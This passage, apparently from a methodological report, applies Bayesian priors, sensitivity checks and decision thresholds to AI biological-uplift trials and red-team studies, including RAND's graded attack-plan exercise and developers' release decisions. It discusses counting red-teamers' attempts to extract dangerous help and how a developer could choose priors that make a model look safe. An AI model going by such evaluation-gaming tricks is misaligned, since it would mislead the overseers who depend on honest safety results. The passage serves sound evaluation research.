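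Active Site had almost ten times as many people but only nine successes. If AI made no difference, a trial with the same standard error would detect a conflict with the forecast prior only about 17% of the time. The Los Alamos pilot is a weaker test of the prior. Even if its first-attempt results were reversed, so that three people succeeded without AI and one with it, the p-value would be 0.07.

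As a trial gets larger, the test comes closer to comparing the prior with the true effect. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) shows that, as data accumulate, the p-value approaches the total prior probability of all parameter values whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value. For the forecast prior and a true effect of zero, that limit is 4.6%, so even a very large trial would only just flag the prior at the 5% level.

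Passing the test is therefore weak support for a prior. With the prior's standard deviation held at 0.5, every prior centred on an odds ratio between 0.15 and 4.1 passes against the Active Site data. The posterior probability that AI helps ranges from below 0.1% for the prior centred on 0.15 to 98% for the one centred on 4.1.

AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, recommends Box's check to programme managers for catching priors that make a system's acceptance inevitable. The check is also useful in AI evaluation, where a developer might favour a prior that makes a model look safe, but it may miss such a prior when the trial is small. Suppose a developer centres the prior on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a trial with Active Site's standard error then finds that AI quadrupled the odds of success. The p-value is 0.054, so the prior passes the check, yet the posterior gives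 only a 0.1% probability that AI even doubles the odds. Reporting the prior's weight, which is 92% here, would show readers how heavily the result depends on the prior.

### What to do about a conflict

Some Bayesians hold that a prior expressing someone's honest beliefs needs no such test. Evans and Moshonov reply that other people will use the results and should know if the prior conflicts with the data, whatever the analyst decides to do about it. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) adds that conclusions can become very sensitive to small changes in the prior when there is such a conflict.

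When the prior conflicts with the data, the cleanest remedy is to collect more data. If that is impossible, Evans and Moshonov suggest repeating the analysis with a non-informative prior. If the conclusions differ too little to matter in practice, the analyst can ignore the conflict.

Widening the prior enough will always make the warning disappear, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that this biases the analysis. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* allows the analyst to move through a sequence of progressively weaker priors until the conflict is gone, arguing that the final prior does not strictly depend on the data. That argument is convincing only if the analyst fixed the sequence beforehand, and even then the data determine where the analyst stops. An uplift team could register one fallback prior in its protocol and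 report the results under both priors. A mixture prior builds a similar fallback into the analysis, though it reacts weakly to conflict in small trials.

### Trying other priors

Even when a prior fits the data, the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior. The simplest way to check is to repeat the analysis over a grid of priors. The table shows the probability that AI helps with Active Site's core tasks under nine of these priors.

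| Centre of the prior (odds ratio) | Standard deviation 0.25 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| 1.65 | 96% | 72% | 49% |
| 2.7 | over 99.9% | 92% | 61% |

None of the nine priors conflicts with the data at the 5% level, but the posterior probability that AI helps ranges from 38% to near certainty depending on which is used. The trial therefore does not establish that AI helps. The probability that AI multiplies the odds of success by more than five depends much less on the prior. It is about 0.5% or less under every prior in the grid, including the one centred on 2.7 with a standard deviation of 1.0, under which the probability was 27% before the trial. A sensitivity analysis should therefore test each conclusion separately.

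The grid of priors should cover a wide range, because three priors centred on 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 would make almost any conclusion look robust. The individual experts' priors, a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic prior are a good starting point. The analyst should also vary the model, as the Active Site team did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because varying the prior doesn't test the model's assumptions about tasks and participants.

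### Tipping points and reverse-Bayes analysis

A tipping-point analysis finds the prior at which the conclusion changes. With the standard deviation held at 0.5, the posterior mean for Active Site is positive when:

m / τ² + y / s² > 0

4m − 0.53 > 0

m > 0.13

That is an odds ratio of 1.14. Anyone who expected AI to raise the odds of success by more than 14% would still have a positive best estimate after seeing the trial. To give at least a 95% probability that AI helps, the posterior mean must be at least 1.645 posterior standard deviations above zero:

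(4m − 0.53) / 6.09 > 1.645 × 0.41

m > 1.15

This is an odds ratio of about 3.1. The forecast prior is centred just below it, at 2.7. The prior's spread also has a tipping point. With the centre kept at 2.7, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.45 would be enough to reach 95%. No elicitation is precise enough to distinguish those two values, so whether the result crosses 95% should not influence a decision.

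Unlike a grid, a tipping-point analysis does not require readers to accept anyone's prior. They only have to decide which side of the tipping point their own beliefs fall on. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists such analyses among the results that a trial with an informative prior might have to report.

Tipping points are an example of reverse-Bayes analysis, which starts from a conclusion and works back to the prior it would require. The method can also measure how stubborn a sceptic would have to be to resist a positive result. For a prior centred on no effect, the probability that AI helps falls below 95% when:

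1/τ² > (y / s²)² / 1.645² − 1/s²

Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices doing biology tasks on computers. A sceptic could remain less than 95% convinced that AI helped them only with a prior standard deviation below 0.07, which means having been 95% sure beforehand that the odds ratio was between 0.87 and 1.15. Hardly anyone can defend so much confidence about a new technology. For Active Site's cell culture task, where the odds ratio was 1.79, any standard deviation below about 1.1 is enough, so even someone who had considered an eightfold change in the odds possible could remain unconvinced by the same standard.

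### Power-scaling

Working out tipping points by hand is easy with one effect and one prior, but a model like Active Site's has many parameters, and refitting it for every alternative prior takes time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) offer a faster check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1, which weakens it if α is below 1 and strengthens it if above, and measure how much the posterior changes. They then do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like removing or adding data.

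For a normal prior, power-scaling leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √α. The table shows the effect of fairly large changes in the Active Site example. Without scaling, the posterior there has an odds ratio of 1.8 and gives a 92% probability that AI helps.

| Change | Posterior odds ratio | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prior halved (α = 0.5) | 1.4 | 77% |
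| Prior doubled (α = 2) | 2.1 | 99% |
| Likelihood halved (α = 0.5) | 2.1 | 95% |
| Likelihood doubled (α = 2) | 1.4 | 85% |

The posterior moves when either the prior or the likelihood changes, as expected when the prior and the data conflict. If it had moved with the prior but hardly at all with the likelihood, that would probably have meant the data contained little information about the effect.

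The method is fast because it reuses the posterior draws from the original fit. To mimic a scaled prior, the software gives each draw a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1. If a few draws get most of the weight, the estimates become unreliable, and the software warns the analyst.

Power-scaling strengthens or weakens an elicited prior but never moves its centre, so it doesn't show how the conclusion would change if the centre were wrong. The forecasting record suggests that the centre is where experts most often err. In a model with partial pooling, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, such as those for the average effect and the variation between tasks, because scaling the distribution of task effects as well would count the change twice. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the diagnostic no longer flags a problem.

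### Checking the software

All of these checks assume that the computer has calculated the posterior correctly. Simulation-based calibration tests that assumption:

1. Draw an effect, and any other unknowns, from the prior.
2. Simulate a trial using those values.
3. Run the analysis on the simulated trial and collect, say, 99 independent posterior draws.
4. Record how many of those draws are below the effect that generated the data.
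5. Repeat many times.

Given the simulated data, the effect that generated them is a random draw from the correct posterior, so its rank among the 99 other draws should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 99. The software's posteriors are too narrow if the true effect ranks near the extremes too often, and too wide if it ranks near the middle too often. A lopsided pattern means the estimates are biased. This test can expose faults such as the half-success correction for empty arms, which made a worse result for AI look slightly better.

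Despite its name, simulation-based calibration does not test whether the experts are well calibrated. It draws the simulated effects from the prior, so an absurd prior passes as easily as a good one.

### How often the design would mislead

Repeated-sampling error rates, which measure how often a design would reach a wrong conclusion over many trials, do expose the experts' assumptions. Suppose a team announces uplift whenever the posterior probability that AI helps exceeds 95%, and every trial has Active Site's standard error of 0.69. The table shows how often the team would announce uplift under three priors. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.61, as before.

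| Prior in the analysis | Announces uplift when AI makes no difference | Announces uplift when the true odds ratio is 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% | 42% |
| Sceptical | 0.6% | 15% |
| Forecast | 48% | 92% |

With the forecast prior, the team would raise a false alarm in almost half of all trials of a useless model. This prior gives a 97.7% probability of a benefit before the trial begins, so the team would conclude that the model helps unless the data were strong enough to overturn that. With the sceptical prior, the team would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss 85% of models that nearly triple the odds. Missing those models may well be the worse failure when the capability is dangerous.

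The FDA advises against using the type I error rate, which is the false alarm rate when there is no effect, to measure how much an informative prior influences a trial. One reason is that the rate is calculated by assuming no effect, whereas the prior is used because there probably is one. This objection is fair for a drug with good earlier trials, but less persuasive for AI uplift, where having no effect is plausible and two panels of forecasters have already overestimated uplift. An uplift team should therefore report the rate anyway.

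The FDA's alternative is to average over plausible effects. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which goes into the final calculation, from the design prior, which generates the effects in the simulations. If the forecast prior is used for both, the design looks excellent, with only about 1% of its claims of uplift being wrong. If the true effects instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 30% are wrong. Using the same prior for both is mostly a test of consistency, because the simulations assume that the experts' forecasts are right.

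A single "probability of success" can hide these errors. In *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials*, Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the majority of recent authors count every positive result as a success, even when the treatment does nothing. Under the design prior centred on zero, the team would announce uplift in 49% of trials. The common definition counts all 49% as successes, although 14 of those percentage points are false alarms. Kunzmann and colleagues prefer to count only positive results where the true effect is large enough to matter.

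### What drug regulators ask for

No regulator has comparable rules for priors in AI uplift trials, so medicine provides the nearest model. The FDA announced its nonbinding draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026, and Penn's paper still described it as a draft in October. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA not only permits Bayesian methods in this guidance but also expects companies to justify their success criteria, priors and simulations in advance.

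A company that wants to use an informative prior for its main result should explain why it needs one and specify it fully in the protocol. It should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against a benefit, and explain any omissions. The FDA also wants an estimate of the prior's effective sample size and simulations of how the analysis would behave if the data contradicted the prior, including a scenario with no effect. The final report should assess any conflict between the prior and the data, show the results under priors that borrow more or less information, and include the code.

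Most of the FDA guidance is about priors built from earlier trials. For example, the main analysis of Rebyota, approved in 2022 to prevent recurrence of *C. difficile* infection, combined a late-stage trial with data from an earlier one. The guidance covers expert elicitation much more briefly. The FDA says elicitation may help decide how heavily to discount earlier data, and asks companies to consult the agency first and set the procedure in advance. A prior for AI uplift that rested almost entirely on opinion would go well beyond the examples in the guidance.

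The FDA warns that if a company used the results of adult trials at full strength as the prior for a trial in children, the adult evidence alone would often meet the usual criterion for success, whatever the results in children. The FDA's answer is to keep the centre of such a prior but widen it. The warning applies directly to the forecast prior, and an uplift team could apply a simple version of the rule by checking, before the trial, whether its prior already meets the team's criterion for success.

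European rules will take longer. The European Medicines Agency's paper mainly lists open questions, including how much weight a prior may carry and which sensitivity analyses to require. The agency plans to publish a draft position in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

A documented prior can still be abused. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland worries that the FDA is giving researchers a way to massage their data towards the result they want. Registering a prior in advance prevents a team from choosing it after seeing the data, but the team can still recruit experts whose views it already knows. Outsiders can judge whether it did so only if the team publishes who was asked and who declined.

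### A reporting checklist

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating each finding in a form that names the population and task, the type of AI access, the comparison, the study period, and the estimated effect with its interval. A report that uses an elicited prior should add:

- the experts' names or roles, their conflicts of interest, the exact questions, and each expert's own distribution
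- the final prior, the pooling rule, and the date the team registered them
- the range of trial results the prior implied, and any changes the experts made after seeing it
- the trial's raw counts, its estimate and its standard error, without any prior
- the prior's weight in each main result, and the probability of each conclusion before the data
- the conflict test chosen in advance, its p-value, and its chance of detecting a badly wrong prior
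- the results for each expert's prior, a sceptical prior, an enthusiastic prior and a conventional default
- the tipping point for every conclusion that could affect a decision
- how often the design would announce uplift when there is none, and miss it when it is large
- the code, software versions and random seeds, with the results of any simulation-based calibration

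## Red-team counts and expert-graded plans

The calculations so far compare two groups of people, each of whom succeeds or fails on their own. Red-team studies often produce other data. In some, there is no comparison group, and researchers count how often a few testers succeed over many attempts to get dangerous help from a model. In others, teams write plans that experts grade on a scale. An analyst can combine an elicited prior with either kind of data, but the likelihood must account for which results are independent and who judged them.

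### Updating a success rate

The beta update used earlier for Active Site's control arm also works for red-team counts. If r of n independent attempts succeed, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + r, b + n − r) posterior, because the binomial likelihood, pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ for a success rate of p, has the same form as the prior.

Red-team studies often record no successes. The usual confidence interval for a proportion then has zero width, which wrongly implies that the success rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends replacing that interval in small AI evaluations with either a better conventional interval or the beta update. The table shows the beta update for 0 successes in 20 attempts under three priors.

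| Prior | Posterior | Mean success rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | 13% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 20.5) | 2.4% | 9% |
| Expert, Beta(1, 19) | Beta(1, 39) | 2.5% | 7% |

The expert prior has a mean of 5% and is equivalent to the uniform prior plus 18 failed attempts. Its upper bound before the test is 15%, about the same as the uniform prior's upper bound after the test. So nearly half of the support for the 7% figure comes from the experts.

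The first two priors are both conventional ways to express ignorance, yet their bounds differ by almost half. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other such symmetric priors can bring the bound for 20 attempts arbitrarily close to zero. All of them also give a 50% chance that the success rate is above one half, which people rarely believe about a rare event. Winkler and colleagues conclude that informative priors are especially valuable when no successes have been observed.

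Their example shows why an expert should see the fitted distribution. A new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the old agent's rate was 0.15%. They set the prior mean to 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%, and the data lowered that upper bound to 0.11%. But the beta distribution that fits those two judgments also gives about a 66% chance that the risk is below one in a million, which a radiologist who accepted both judgments might well reject.

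### The rule of three

A well-known shortcut needs no prior. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For 20 attempts it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound for 20 failures is 21%.

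Winkler and colleagues explain that with a Beta(1, b) prior, the rule becomes 3/(n + b). To bound the success rate at 1%, a team needs about 300 failures in a row under a uniform prior and about 280 under the expert prior. The expert prior reduces the number of attempts needed by 18 whatever the target, which matters much more in a test of 20 attempts than in one of 300.

An upper bound is a poor input to another calculation. Suppose none of 20 attempts succeed without AI and 3 of 20 succeed with it. An analyst who cautiously sets the baseline at its upper bound of 13% will conclude that AI makes almost no difference, because the success rate with AI is 15%. Winkler and colleagues had the same problem when a newborn was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the test's false-positive rate with the rule of three implied a 1.8% chance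 that the child had the disorder, while using the posterior mean, from a prior based on medical advice, implied 5.3%. They recommend keeping the whole posterior.

The full posterior can also predict the results of the next test. After 20 failures, the chance of at least one success in another 20 attempts is 49% under the uniform prior and 34% under the expert prior. A developer whose first test had no successes should therefore not be surprised if a second test of the same size has at least one.

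### Several attempts by the same person

Those figures assume independent attempts. If 4 people make five attempts each, a skilled tester may succeed repeatedly while a less skilled one keeps failing. The formula for correlated experts applies here too. With k attempts per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's attempts, it gives:

equivalent independent attempts = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

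With ρ at 0.5, the 20 attempts carry as much information as 20/3, or about 7, independent attempts. Doubling the test to 40 attempts by the same four people would raise this only to 7.3, and no number of attempts by them could raise it above 8. Twenty people making one attempt each would provide the full 20.

A beta-binomial model handles the correlation directly. Each tester has a personal success rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean p is the average across testers. When ρ is 0.5, the chance that one tester fails five times is:

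(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5)

Raising this to the fourth power gives the likelihood for four such testers. The upper bound is then 28% under the uniform prior, compared with 13% for independent attempts. Under the expert prior, it is 10% instead of 7%. The expert prior matters more here because the test contains less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

The correlation also needs a prior, because when every attempt fails, the results provide little information about how much testers differ. The uniform prior's bound could then be anywhere from 13% with no correlation to 45% if each person always gets the same result. Experts could supply the prior by estimating how often a tester who has succeeded once would succeed again.

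Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with clustered questions, which raise the same problem. Of the methods they tried, only the Bayesian model with clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. The comparison somewhat favored that model, because the simulations drew the true values from the same priors that the analysis used. In further simulations where the priors didn't match, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

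### Whose success rate?

A red-team success rate, even if precisely estimated, may not match the success rate of any real users. Professional red-teamers choose the attempts most likely to work and learn from each failure, so they probably succeed more often than ordinary users making similar requests. But an attacker who spends months might do better than a tester who spends an afternoon.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a success rate estimates something only once researchers have specified what counts as success, which goals the attempts sample, and under what conditions people make the attempts. The mix of goals alone can change the rate severalfold. Suppose testers achieve none of ten hard goals and six of ten easy ones, a success rate of 30%. If 90% of the goals that matter are hard, the relevant rate is 6%.

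How researchers count attempts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that counted one method as successful if any of its 392 responses succeeded, while the other method had only one response. An attempt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. If an expert estimates the chance of success in one try and an analyst counts success within 392, their figures could therefore differ by a factor of 98 even though they hold the same belief. The elicitation question has to specify the testers, the tasks, the time allowed and the number of tries, and the data have to be collected under the same conditions.

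### Errors in judging success

Somebody, or some software, must also decide whether each attempt succeeded. If a judge correctly recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures, the expected success rate is:

observed rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

When successes are rare, wrongly passed failures can outnumber real successes even if the judge passes only a small share of failures. If the true success rate is 2%, a judge who recognises 80% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures will report a rate of 6.5% on average, and about three-quarters of the reported successes will be mistakes. Judging errors can also make two equally successful models appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 46%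 and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each.

Missed successes matter most when the count is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If judges recognise only 60% of real successes, the upper bound after 20 apparent failures rises from 13% to 22% under the uniform prior. An analyst can estimate *t* and *f* by having a second panel recheck a sample of the verdicts, and can put priors on both so that the posterior reflects uncertainty about them.

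### RAND's study of graded plans

The best-known red-team study with a comparison group is the RAND exercise mentioned earlier, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams wrote plans and experts graded them, so the study did not count successes. It tested language models from the summer of 2023 and is now mainly of interest for its design. A more recent RAND study, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could make initial use of specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs.

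The study had 15 teams, called cells, of three people each. Twelve of them formed the main comparison. For each of four fictional scenarios, one cell had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models. Each cell had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. The study used the remaining three cells, all with a model, in a side investigation of how experience affected the results.

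Four experts graded the plans for biological feasibility and four others graded them for operational feasibility, all on a scale from 1 to 9. They submitted scores in advance and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained their reasoning first, followed by the one who gave the highest, and after discussion everyone gave a final score. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, so that a plan strong on one but very weak on the other would score poorly.

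The eight main cells with a language model averaged 3.30 for viability, and the four without averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 was not significant (p = 0.64). Cells with one model scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only cells, and cells with the other scored 0.56 lower. Neither difference was significant. No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range.

The published scores give a standard error of 0.46 for the main difference and a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the study could have detected a difference of about 1.0. That is roughly the threshold for significance, so the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the findings should not be considered conclusive and were more useful for shaping later research. SecureBio's *The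 Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* similarly argues that people may read uplift studies in general as showing no risk, when the right reading is that the design can't detect the risk.

Differences between the cells probably mattered more than access to a model. In one scenario, three cells using the same model scored from below 2 to 5.24. The highest-scoring cell consisted of people experienced with language models, but judging from its logs, its score appears to have come from careful reading of the scientific literature. Its score is also not quite comparable with the rest, because only four experts graded its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

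### Adding a prior to graded plans

Mouton and colleagues did not use a prior. To see what one would do, suppose a panel had expected AI to raise the average viability score by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented. The normal update gives:

prior precision = 1 / 0.5² = 4

data precision = 1 / 0.457² = 4.8

posterior mean = (4 × 0.5 + 4.8 × −0.22) / 8.8 = 0.11

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √8.8 = 0.34

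The probability that AI helps falls from 84% to 62%, and the probability that it adds more than a full point falls from 16% to under 1%. The second result is more useful, but the normal update slightly overstates its certainty because the standard error is itself estimated from 12 cells.

The cell has to be the unit of analysis, as it was in RAND's own test, because the three people in each cell write one plan and so produce one result. Treating the 36 members of the main cells as separate observations would shrink the standard error to 0.26. The same prior would then give only a 39% probability that AI helps, with more confidence than the data justify.

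A fuller model separates the sources of variation:

score = scenario + δ × AI access + cell + grader + residual

Here δ is the effect of AI and gets the elicited prior. The scenario term allows some scenarios to be harder than others, the cell term covers differences in talent and approach, and the grader term covers how strict each expert is. Twelve cells provide little information about how much cells differ, so that spread needs a prior too. An analyst could ask experts how far apart two cells with the same tools and scenario would typically score.

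Experts will struggle to give a prior for δ unless they know what a point on the scale means. The analyst could show them a few graded plans on a harmless topic, or convert the scale into something more concrete, such as how many of a plan's steps a specialist would have to correct.

Averaging over graders reduces the noise from their disagreement but not the variation between cells. Suppose cells' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual graders' scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. With four independent graders, the variance of a plan's average score is 0.64 + 1/4, or 0.89. Doubling the number of graders lowers this variance by only 14%, whereas doubling the number of cells halves the variance of the estimated effect.

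Graders who have discussed the plans with one another are not independent. Their final scores may be close together because one persuasive grader led the others into the same error. An analyst should therefore estimate disagreement from the private scores that graders gave before the discussion, even if the final scores are better estimates of quality.

If the same people grade every plan, consistent strictness does little harm because it cancels out of the comparison, but an error that depends on AI access does not cancel. For example, graders might mistake a language model's fluent writing for competence. If the analyst thinks this could shift the difference by about 0.3 points either way, they should add 0.3² to the variance of the estimate, which raises the standard error from 0.46 to 0.55. Only better grading, not more cells, would reduce this part of the uncertainty.

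### When the same experts supply the prior and the grades

Few people know enough about biological weapons to judge a plan, and they are also the obvious choice for an elicitation panel. Their opinions could then enter the analysis twice, once openly as the prior and again through the scores, which the analyst treats as data.

Suppose AI makes no difference, but the graders expect it to add 0.5 points and can tell which plans had AI assistance. They unintentionally resolve doubtful cases in favour of those plans, which produces a difference of 0.25 points in a study with RAND's standard error. With the experts' prior from the example above, the probability that AI helps rises from 84% to 86%. If the grading had been fair and the observed difference zero, that probability would have fallen to 75%. A test for prior-data conflict would not detect the bias, because the biased grades bring the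 data closer to the prior.

Shared errors also make the posterior too narrow. If w is the prior weight and ρ is now the correlation between the error in the prior mean and the error in the trial's estimate, the variance of the combined estimate is:

w²τ² + (1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)ρτs

The ordinary update leaves out the last term. In this example, w is 0.45, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise the standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.41.

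RAND's study had no prior, so this double-counting could not occur, but the study does show how small the field is. RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific supplied all 45 participants and four of the eight graders. If a repeat also recruited its elicitation panel from those two organisations, colleagues would be predicting, producing and grading the same results.

The most direct remedy is to use separate panels for eliciting priors and grading plans, preferably from different institutions. This helps less if both panels have read the same papers and share the same worries. The elicitation panel could include people who understand how novices use AI but are not qualified to grade a plan, such as those who have run uplift trials in other subjects.

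Blinding prevents graders from acting on their expectations, even if the other panel has the same ones. Gupta and colleagues concealed from their graders which plans had model assistance. But a model's style can give it away, so an editor could put all the plans into a standard format before grading. Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which plans involved AI. Someone flipping a coin would classify at least 10 of 12 plans correctly only about 2% of the time. Before they start, the graders could also record how large an effect they expect. If those who expected more uplift gave relatively higher scores to the AI plans, their expectations probably affected the grading.

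The team should also register the prior before grading begins, and ideally before the cells start work, because the prior of an expert who has read the plans would already reflect the trial's data. The same applies to thresholds. Gupta and colleagues chose two of theirs in discussion with subject experts, which is reasonable if the discussion happens before anyone sees the scores.

If a team cannot find enough experts for two panels, it should use the experts it has as graders, because a sceptical or weakly informative prior can replace an elicited one, but there is no comparable substitute for a competent grader.

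## Decisions on deployment and on the size of the next study

A posterior can help a developer decide whether to release a model as it is or add safeguards first, once someone has decided how much uplift is enough to matter and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The developer can use the same judgments to work out whether another study is worth running.

### From a posterior to a decision

Suppose that safeguards are worth adding only if AI at least doubles novices' odds of success. A developer can then make two errors. A miss is releasing a model without safeguards it needed, and a false alarm is adding safeguards it did not need. If P is the posterior probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2, the expected cost of each choice is:

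no safeguards: P × cost of a miss

safeguards: (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost whenever P is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The table applies this threshold to the Active Site trial's core tasks, using the illustrative forecast prior, a flat prior, and a sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.5.

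| Prior | Probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2, before the trial | After the trial | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 73% | 38% | Yes |
| Flat | – | 9% | No |
| Sceptical | 8% | 3% | No |

The trial substantially changed both the forecaster's and the sceptic's beliefs, but the decision still depends on which prior is used. This holds for any official who considers a miss between about 1.6 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who considers a miss 50 times as bad would add safeguards under all three priors, so it is worth checking this ratio before arguing about whose prior is right.

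A single cut-off treats an odds ratio of 2.1 the same as one of 10. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), on whether to launch or roll back a new policy, uses a more general rule, which averages the loss from each action over the whole posterior and selects the action with the smaller average loss. If the harm is proportional to the extra share of novices who succeed, and the baseline success rate is 6.6%, the average gain in success rate is about 5 percentage points under the forecast prior and slightly below zero under the other two. The general rule uses more of the posterior, but a cut-off is easier to register in advance and harder to adjust later.

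### Rules that developers use

Amazon's study of attack plans judged uplift by a rule that did not use a prior. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if the gain on any metric was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and was at least 10% of the metric's range. Both conditions had to hold when participants wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise earlier plans. Only the radiological domain met this test. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the scientific side, and the biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift.

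The 10% condition prevents a trivial gain from triggering the rule in a large study. But it also makes misses likely, because even if the true gain on a metric is exactly 10% of the range, the observed gain will reach that level only about half the time. Requiring success in both comparisons makes a miss even more likely, though having many metrics increases the chance that at least one will trigger the rule. The requirement is also hard to justify because a real attacker can use the model in whichever way works. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

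A Bayesian version of Amazon's rule would use the probability that the true gain exceeds 10% of the range. Suppose the observed gain is 8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 4. Under Amazon's rule, this would count as no material uplift, but with a flat prior there is a 31% chance that the true gain is above 10 points.

Gupta and colleagues also required plans to reach a minimum chance of success, as estimated by experts, and based the minimums on historical cases. For radiological weapons, the minimum chance of delivery was 7%, because 3 of 42 recorded plots had led to the use of a weapon. With so few plots, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 20%. The model-assisted plans averaged 23%, so this uncertainty probably did not affect the finding.

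In 2025, Anthropic judged the uplift from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against thresholds, as the models' system card describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. The uplift was 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that fivefold uplift would add significant risk.

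Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out a dangerous capability, and released the model with stricter safeguards. A rough calculation supports that decision. With a flat prior, the probability that Opus 4's true uplift exceeded 2.8-fold is 29% if the ± figures are standard deviations across about nine people per group, and 43% if they are standard errors. Both probabilities are well above a 10% threshold. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stricter safeguards, the corresponding probabilities are 0.5% and 20%, so the decision could depend on what the ± figures mean.

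Anthropic's more recent reports rely less on ratios. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked PhD biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. It would have considered the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Because the threshold does not use the control group, it measures what people can do with the model rather than uplift.

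In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Even one plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model would have counted as notable, but no plan met both criteria. If one in ten such people could produce such a plan, a trial of ten would still have a 35% chance of finding none.

Developers now often add safeguards before they have clear evidence of uplift. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it acknowledged lacking definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three GPT-5.6 models the same classification. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, although it says it is difficult to be fully confident. These decisions are consistent with a low probability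 threshold, but neither company states one.

### What a miss would cost

A threshold based on the costs of errors requires an estimate of the harm that uplift would cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates it for attacks by individuals or very small groups, using a model with six inputs:

- how many people have the relevant background
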